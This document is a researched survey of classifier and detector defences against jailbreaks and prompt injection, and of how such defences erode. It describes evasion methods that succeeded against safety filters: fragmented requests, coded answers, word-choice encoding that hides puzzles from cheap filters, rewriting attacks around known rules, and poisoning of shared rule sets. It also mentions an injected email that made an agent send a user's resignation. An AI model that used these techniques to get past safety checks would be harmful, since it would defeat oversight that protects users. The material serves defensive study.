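1. They listed kinds of content to block and kinds to allow, such as acquiring restricted chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. They call this list a constitution.
2. A model without refusal training wrote prompts and answers for each entry.
3. Programs translated and paraphrased these examples, and applied known jailbreak techniques to them.
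4. A language model invented further attacks.
5. The researchers added harmless prompts from contractors and trained two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers.

The second classifier updates its score with each token of an answer, so it can stop the model before the answer is finished. If a new danger appears, the company can add it to the list and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks. The list also needs entries for allowed content, which teach the classifier not to block every mention of chemistry.

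Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks of a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for each one. About 183 people were active, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent some 4,700 hours on the task. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the first classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Many of the best results came from making the question so vague that it was nearly harmless, or from getting the model to write very long answers that happened to mention what the graders were looking for.

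However, this prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary requests that Claude's users sent. The researchers then built a practical version, testing many combinations of thresholds and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations. This version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real requests refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but those jailbreaks came from a static attack set. The invited participants had never attacked this version, so the well-known result of thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak comes from the prototype, not from the system with the equally well-known 0.38-point increase in refusals.

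*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in about 695,000 attempts against a pair of classifiers with a low refusal rate. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail. Four got all eight answered. The attackers reported that finding one of those four took 27 hours on average.

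The attackers had found two weaknesses. Some scattered a request through harmless material and had the model reassemble it, so the input classifier received only fragments. Others got the model to answer in code, for instance with innocent names for sensitive substances. The output classifier couldn't recognise these answers because it never received the prompt that explained the code. The network monitors that Ptacek and Newsham studied had failed for a similar reason: they didn't interpret traffic the way the receiving computer did.

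These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult four-choice science questions, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. Guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get bad advice, though the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the prompt and the answer together. In 226,000 attempts, people found two high-risk jailbreaks, one of which got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a smaller one in front of it. The smaller classifier costs a third as much and reads every exchange, but passes on only about 10% of them. Together, the two cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic.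 The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms, since a false alarm only sends the exchange to the larger one.

Participants in the paid programme found five high-risk jailbreaks against this two-stage system, none of which got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A prize programme therefore gives only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires.

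### Filters that compute less than the model

The two-stage system saves money because a small model can judge most prompts. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a certain amount of computation. One version relies on repeated squaring. Start with 2, and at each step square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth number is 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using many computers at once doesn't help. But somebody who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 −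 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find the two factors. The sender can therefore instantly make a puzzle that takes everyone else an hour to solve.

The attacker then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. Suppose a harmless request can begin with "Hi" or "Hello", continue with "could you" or "would you", and ask the model to "suggest" or "recommend" a "film" or "movie". These four choices allow 16 versions, so they can carry four binary digits. A longer prompt can carry a whole puzzle. Since the puzzle's digits look random, the word choices look like any other user's. The model reads the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A filter that has to finish before the puzzle can be solved can't detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

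The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't use the model's internals when it judges a prompt.
- The filter has to pass nearly all harmless prompts.
- The model looks for such puzzles and obeys what they contain.

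The last assumption is the least realistic, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, through a flaw that people had considered purely theoretical.

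They also examine some ways around the result. A filter could rewrite every prompt before passing it on, which would scramble the word choices, but this fails if the attacker's encoding can survive the rewriting. A slower filter could solve the puzzle, but then the defender has to run something about as powerful as the model and consider whether the filter itself is safe. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a much slower filter doesn't help. Checking answers can also fail when it is hard to judge whether they are harmful, as with a long business plan.

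Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this one rules out a guarantee for every case. It doesn't establish how hard it is to get past a filter on any model people use today, or how often attackers succeed. CodeChameleon is a roughly similar attack in practice, since the models could decrypt its prompts and weaker filters couldn't. But the prompts were visibly strange, and o3 caught nearly all of them. The theorem supports the narrower advice that defenders should be suspicious of a filter much weaker than the model behind it, and should use what the model has computed about the prompt if they can.

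### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that both miss.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem. They give no separate success rates for the combinations. The three detectors whose design is public were all small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

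Cunningham and colleagues combined two less similar detectors, a classifier that reads the text and a linear probe that reads the numbers the guarded model calculates while processing the text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, much as Graham's filter added up scores for words. Because the model has already calculated these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover this kind of probe, because the theorem assumes a filter that can't use the model's internals.

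The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and applying its label to every token would train the probe to flag the harmless part too. The researchers therefore made the penalty depend mainly on the highest-scoring tokens, by weighting each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is its score. For example, if three tokens score −3, −3 and +2, the last gets about 99% of the weight. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger the probe.

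On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier, and the two together did much better than either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for combining the detectors on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates it.

In the final system the probe watches every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. The classifier then gives its own score, and the system calculates

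final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, if the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. With a threshold of 0, the system would block the exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it. A combined score also avoids adding together the two detectors' false positives, which would happen if the system blocked every exchange that either detector flagged.

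The table compares the four systems, with running costs relative to the first:

| System | Running cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

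The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the last system in the table on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It counts any real attacks that were refused, so the share of harmless requests refused was probably a little lower. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older type of system in this table had already reached 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

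The gain in security is less certain. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the last system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. But at the first system's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about four. Even if the new system were no better, attackers would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The questions and prizes also changed between tests, and all of these figures are Anthropic's own. They do support the claim that a filter can use much less compute by reading the model's internals, without becoming noticeably easier to beat.

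### Spending more on adversarial training

Another reply is to train the classifier on attacks designed against it, since training on a fixed collection of old attacks isn't enough. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers had trained it against prompt injection and reported an attack success rate of 2%. Their adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when a program generates new attacks against the current model during training, and then only against those types of attack.

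Howe and colleagues measured how well adversarial training works as attacker and defender use more compute. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam. The attacker could add a few tokens to each message and, in the main attack, had white-box access to the classifier. Each round of adversarial training used 1,000 examples.

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model nearly 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. But on spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

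The researchers then measured how much more computation an attacker needs to keep the same success rate when the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training. For every model size in the study, the attacker needed less than twice as much, so each doubling favored the attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling by the defender requires the attacker to use 50% more. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, and the attacker only about 58 times as much.

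Larger models reduced this advantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, attacking a sufficiently large classifier could eventually take more compute than defending it. Running a large classifier on every prompt also takes a lot of compute, which Anthropic's two-stage systems were meant to avoid.

These comparisons concern how fast each side's effort grows, not which side expends more in total. The defender trains a classifier once and uses it on every message, whereas the attacker in these experiments had to search again for each one. For a spammer with a million messages to send, even a cheap search for each could cost more than the messages earn. The defender loses this advantage if one attack works on many prompts, which is why Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks.

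## Updating prompt detectors since 2024: retraining, quick fixes and generated rules

Most tests of prompt classifiers keep the classifier fixed while people attack it. But a company can retrain its classifier every week or add a rule soon after a new attack, and since 2024 researchers have measured how much this helps. Updates have worked very well against jailbreaks that were not written to evade the detector, but attackers who could study the updated defence quickly regained part of their earlier success.

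### Ten months of jailbreaks

To measure how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date, researchers need to know when attacks appeared. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, such as Reddit and Discord.

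The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The votes don't show who used which jailbreak, so the researchers simulated usage. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, with about half the draws weighted towards those with the most votes, which a novice would find first, and half towards those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user would try. They attached a different harmful request to each.

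They trained a classifier on the first month, using a language model with 3 billion parameters, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. It seems to have declined more slowly than the Android malware detectors, but the data probably understate how fast it declined. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website were copies of only 76 texts with different requests attached, so a classifier that had learned a popular text would keep recognising it for months.

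### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues then tried self-training. Each week the current classifier labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far. For comparison, they also retrained a classifier every week with human labels for every prompt:

| Training | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
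| --- | --- | --- |
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Every week, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Every week, with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut the misses from about 4% to 0.3%, and human labels brought no further improvement.

A classifier can learn from its own labels because new jailbreaks usually borrow from old ones. Suppose a jailbreak in April combines a familiar role-play with a new phrase. The classifier recognises the role-play and labels the prompt an attack, and retraining on that label teaches it that the new phrase is suspicious too. It can then catch a jailbreak in May that uses only the phrase. If the May jailbreak had appeared first, the classifier would have labelled it harmless, and retraining would have reinforced the mistake.

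Self-training needs a good initial detector and frequent updates. With only one week of labelled data at the start, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% for human labels. Self-training every two months caught 95.5%, the same as never retraining. A smaller model, TinyLlama, caught 94.6% at a 1% false positive rate with its own labels and 99.7% with human ones.

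They also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about. The retrained classifier caught 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than without retraining. In the Android experiments, such uncertain cases had been the most useful to label, but those labels didn't come from the detector. Here the classifier supplied its own labels, and the cases it is least sure about are the ones it is most likely to mislabel.

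The most important limit is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get past it. The people who posted on JailbreakChat were trying to get past the training of models such as ChatGPT, and this classifier didn't exist yet. The data therefore contain none of the adversarial drift that the classifier would cause.

An attacker who targeted the detector could exploit its self-training. A jailbreak that the detector misses enters the next training set labeled "harmless", so retraining makes the detector more likely to miss similar ones. Piet and colleagues say that self-training didn't poison their detector because the drift was slow, but an attacker can make the drift fast by searching for wordings far from anything in the training data.

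### Testing a suspected jailbreak on other requests

Piet and colleagues designed a second detector for jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. A jailbreak that people share has to work with many different harmful requests, whatever its wording. Their program tests for this as follows:

1. Check the model's answer with a toxicity detector, and continue only if the answer is harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the prompt's harmful request from the rest, which may be a jailbreak.
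3. Attach ten other harmful requests to the rest, each about a different kind of harm, and send them to a small language model.
4. Count the kinds of harm in the ten answers. If there are at least five, the prompt contained a jailbreak.

The program counts kinds of harm because a count of harmful answers could be misleading. Suppose a user sends a long, violent story that a model continues without any jailbreak. The model might continue the story each time instead of answering any of the ten new requests. That would produce ten harmful answers but only one kind of harm, so the program would correctly not classify the story as a general jailbreak.

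At a 1% false positive rate, this method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, which was worse than the retrained classifier. But it did much better against two attack programs that were absent from the training data. The table counts only prompts that produced harmful answers:

| Attack program | Caught by the retrained classifier | Caught by testing other requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
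| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

(This AutoDAN is not Zhu and colleagues' program of the same name.)

An attacker can remove a phrase from a jailbreak much more easily than its ability to work with many requests, because losing that ability makes the jailbreak less useful. But an attacker who needs only one answer can write a jailbreak for a single request, and the test will miss it. Random-looking text also interfered with the second step, which explains many of the misses in the table. The test starts only after the model has written a harmful answer, so it can find new attacks but can't stop them from succeeding the first time. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add confirmed jailbreaks to the classifier's training data.

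### How often to retrain

A simple illustrative model can use the measured decline to show when retraining is worth its cost. Every number in it except the rate of decline is invented.

Suppose the share of attacks that a detector misses rises by *r* a month and returns to its starting value after each retraining. If the company retrains every *T* months, the average increase is half of *r* × *T*. With *n* attacks a month, a cost of *c* for each missed attack and a cost of *K* for each retraining, the company pays

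*K* ÷ *T* + *c* × *n* × *r* × *T* ÷ 2

a month. Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*K* ÷ (*c* × *n* × *r*)).

Piet and colleagues' fixed detector went from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, so *r* is about 0.0059. If retraining costs $5,000, a missed attack costs $10 and there are 10,000 attacks a month, the monthly costs are:

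| Interval | Retraining | Additional missed attacks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | $21,670 | $70 | about $21,700 |
| One month | $5,000 | $300 | $5,300 |
| Four months | $1,250 | $1,180 | about $2,400 |
| Nine months | $560 | $2,660 | about $3,200 |

The best interval between retrainings is about four months. It would fall to about 12 days if a missed attack cost $1,000, or if self-training reduced the cost of each retraining to $50. Because the formula uses a square root, a fourfold error in the rate of decline only doubles or halves the interval.

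### Why the formula fails when attackers respond

The formula assumes that misses rise at the same rate whatever the defender does. That is plausible if attackers ignore the detector, but an adaptive attacker starts searching for a new attack as soon as an update blocks the old one. Misses then stay low while the search lasts and jump when it succeeds.

Suppose attackers need a time *s* after each update to find an evasion, and that half of the 10,000 monthly attacks then get through. At $10 each, these cost the company $50,000 a month until the next update. With the same $5,000 for each retraining, the monthly costs are:

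| Time attackers need | Retrain as soon as they succeed | Retrain every four months | Never retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week (a quarter of a month) | $20,000 | about $48,000 | $50,000 |
| One day | $150,000 | about $51,000 | $50,000 |

The four-month interval is now almost as bad as never retraining, because attackers are blocked for only one week in sixteen. In general, retraining is worthwhile only if it costs less than the damage attackers would otherwise do in the time they spend searching for a new way past the detector. If the search takes a week, that damage is $12,500, and the company should retrain weekly. If it takes a day, the damage is only about $1,700, and keeping up with the attackers costs three times as much as the attacks do.

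A company in the second situation has to make updates cheaper or make the attacker's search take longer. It can't estimate *s* from a static attack set, because *s* depends on how attackers respond to the new detector. Nasr and colleagues' program often got past a fixed classifier within a few dozen attempts, so a determined attacker may need much less than a day.

The model also assumes that every update forces attackers to start again. If the company retrains only on recent attacks, attackers can return to older ones, as the spammers did when Dalvi and colleagues repeated their game. Piet and colleagues avoided this by keeping all earlier data, but the training set then grows every week.

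### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing it once

Updates also take time if the company has to wait for many examples of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing as few as one example. They assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it couldn't stop it at the time.

A language model first summarises how the observed jailbreak works, and then writes up to 1,000 similar ones with other harmful requests. The company uses these to update its defences. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing so, including these two:

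- Retraining a prompt classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the generated jailbreaks and on harmless prompts.
- Having a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A simple one might match "lottery" with either an "o" or a zero. The model tests its patterns on the generated jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and revises them.

The researchers tested both on three language models from 2023 and 2024, using six types of jailbreak. After one example of each type, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of those types by 99.6% on average. For altered versions it hadn't been trained on, the reduction was 93.6%. If half of all attacks had succeeded before the update, 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed after it. The regular expressions also cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against the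 altered versions.

Most of the classifier's improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers retrained it on repeated copies of the single observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests. With 1,000 generated examples per type, about 1.3% succeeded. The number of harmless prompts it blocked hardly changed.

These tests were still static, because the researchers chose the alterations in advance, such as a different code or added misspellings, without trying to get past the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. They also warn against relying on it alone when a single harmful answer can do serious damage. A company can wait to learn from the first successful attack if the result is a fraudulent email, but it may not want to if the result helps someone build a weapon.

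Later work has moved this approach closer to practice. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for continual updates by showing that a fixed version of LlamaGuard detected 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks across three types of jailbreak. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that screens real traffic. The system around it monitors this traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful topics the classifier doesn't yet cover. When it confirms one, three AI agents produce an updated classifier, and the paper follows six such rounds. It also notes that the usual test collections rarely add new attacks, so a classifier can keep scoring well on them while missing newer ones.

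### How Google and OpenAI retrain their models

Developers can look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Google and OpenAI both run programs that attack their own models, then use the successful attacks to retrain the model itself, not just a filter in front of it. Retraining a model takes longer than updating a filter, and Piet and colleagues note that a model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

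*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. Attack programs wrote hidden instructions that got Gemini 2.0 to reveal private information, such as a passport number in the user's conversation. Another program used these instructions to generate thousands more. The researchers paired each successful attack with a response that did what the user asked and ignored the hidden instructions, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs.

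Attacks written for Gemini 2.0 mostly stopped working. On 1,799 prompts, their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then ran three of the attack programs again, this time against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic both write readable text, while Beam Search adds random tokens:

| Attack program | Private data leaves through | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
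| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than the test with old attacks had suggested. Google's researchers say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the second test.

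The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar, which may be why TAP's calendar attacks still succeeded almost every time. But Beam Search failed completely in the same setting, so the gap in the training data can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability also made it more vulnerable to persuasive, readable text.

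Adding a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted material in the prompt worked much better. It cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning had already held TAP to 10.8% on the older model, so most of the protection came from the warning, not the retraining. The warning can also stop a model from sharing information when the user wants it to. All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

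OpenAI announced a similar process for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which is meant to find weaknesses before criminals do. The training rewards the attacker for attacks that work, so it improves as it finds them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains updated agents against its "best automated attacker", prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

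TechInformed reports that OpenAI released a retrained model after its automated tests found a new class of attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one demonstration in which a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox got it to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trained the new version on attacks like this.

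A developer has some advantages in this search because it can run as many tests as it can pay for without having its accounts closed. But fixing one attack is little evidence that a detector will stop attacks the program hasn't found, and the Gemini results show how large that difference can be. OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web.

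### Rules that language models write

A person has to study new attacks before writing a rule by hand, but a language model can now do that work. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write new filter rules against prompt injection.

The system starts with 24 detection and protection methods. Some are short programs that look for patterns in text, and others are instructions for a language model that judges whatever the programs let through. When an attack gets past both, the system responds in four steps:

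1. A language model receives a summary of the missed attacks, such as their length and keywords, along with similar attacks from the past. It proposes up to three rules.
2. A program tests each rule. The rule has to match every missed attack and may flag at most one of five harmless examples.
3. A second language model reviews the rule. If the rule fails, the first model tries again, for up to five rounds.
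4. A final filter removes rules that are too broad.

The fourth step is necessary because five harmless examples are a weak test. A rule that blocks one harmless input in five would still pass the second step about 74% of the time.

Liang and colleagues tested the system on 200 new attacks of nine types, hidden in files, search results and web pages. With the original methods, between 77% and 80% of the attacks succeeded against three AI agents. The system then wrote new rules from the attacks it had missed among 100 of the 200. Of its 77 attempts, 18 produced acceptable rules, 24 in total, and the final filter kept four. With these four rules, the attack success rate fell to about 39%.

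That result is less general than it looks, because the test included the 100 attacks the system had learned from. The improvement was also concentrated in three types of attack, which almost stopped working. Four other types succeeded about as often as before, and the remaining two had never worked against these agents. The four rules were narrow, each matching a single line within a certain range of lengths that had high randomness and contained a particular kind of command.

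In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the system one type of attack at a time and tested it only on attacks it hadn't been given. The share it detected rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. When they gave it all the types at once, it couldn't find any acceptable rules because the attacks had too little in common.

### What happened when the attacker could read the rules

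Liang and colleagues then gave an attacker the text of the four rules. They took 113 attacks that the updated system had blocked, and had a language model rewrite them. It could try each one up to five times and learned after each try whether the system had blocked it. The results were:

| Result | Attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Evaded the rules within five tries | 38 |
| Still blocked after five tries | 25 |
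| Could not evade the rules in this experiment | 50 |

The last group of attacks contained text that the rules matched directly, such as the attacker's web address, and that the attacker wasn't allowed to change in the experiment. Of the other attacks, 60% evaded the rules. A real attacker could often register another address, so the overall evasion rate of 34% may be too low. On the other hand, the researchers checked only whether the rewritten attacks passed the filter, not whether they still worked on an agent.

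The system then received the 38 successful attacks and wrote one more rule, which caught all of them but raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. For a service with a million harmless inputs a day, that would mean 20,000 false alarms instead of 4,000. The system had to write a rule that matched the 38 attacks, so catching them was the minimum expected result. The attacker didn't get another turn, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the new rule would have kept working.

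### Poisoning through updates

Attackers can poison a system that writes its own rules, just as they could poison the systems that generated worm signatures. The danger grows when many users share the results. Liang and colleagues' system has an optional service through which participants can exchange attack samples and rules. If a malicious participant submitted a hundred ordinary invoices labeled as prompt injections, the system might write a rule that blocks invoices for everyone who adopts it. A participant could also submit a rule that looks useful but leaves a gap for a later attack.

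Liang and colleagues therefore turned sharing off by default. A shared rule takes effect only after it passes automatic tests, a separate automated review and an inspection by human experts. They acknowledge that a plausible contribution might still deceive the experts, and that someone who stole an operator's login could bypass these checks. They did not test a poisoning attack. Human inspection also reduces the speed that made automatic rules attractive, at least for rules that come from elsewhere.

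Even without sharing, attackers can interfere with updates. The system writes rules in at most ten runs a day, so that a flood of attacks can't run up a large bill. But an attacker could use up those runs with worthless attacks and send the real one later that day.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) relies on public sources instead. It searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its knowledge bases without human help. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, which it uses as a sign of quality. Automating the search saves a great deal of work, but anyone can publish a dataset, and its promoters can make it look popular.

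### Whether fast rule-writing weakens the case for learned detectors

Graham's spam filter was attractive because nobody had to study each new kind of spam. Learned detectors have lost much of that advantage now that a language model can analyse a new attack and write the rule, but they still seem to generalise better. Peng and colleagues gave both methods the same examples, and the regular expressions did well only until the attacks changed. Liang and colleagues' four rules also worked less well on types of attack they hadn't been written for.

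In Liang and colleagues' system, the rules also catch only a minority of attacks by themselves. On four collections of known attacks, the pattern-matching programs alone detected between 3% and 48%, while the complete system, which includes a language model's judgement, detected between 82% and 100%. The programs had no false positives, though, and took about a hundredth of a second per input, compared with about five seconds for the complete system in the same test. A language model wrote the new rules, so a defender who uses them still relies on a learned system to produce them.

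Generated rules are probably most useful as temporary repairs. A new rule can only add to what the filter blocks, and an analyst can read it and delete it if it causes problems. Retraining a classifier can change how it classifies prompts unrelated to the new attack, so a careful company retests it before using it.

But the effects of repeated updates add up. If every update raised the false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points, as the one in Liang and colleagues' experiment did, the filter would block about one harmless input in six after ten updates. Their system keeps its rule collection small by removing rules that no longer match anything, but an attacker who waits long enough might then be able to reuse an old attack.
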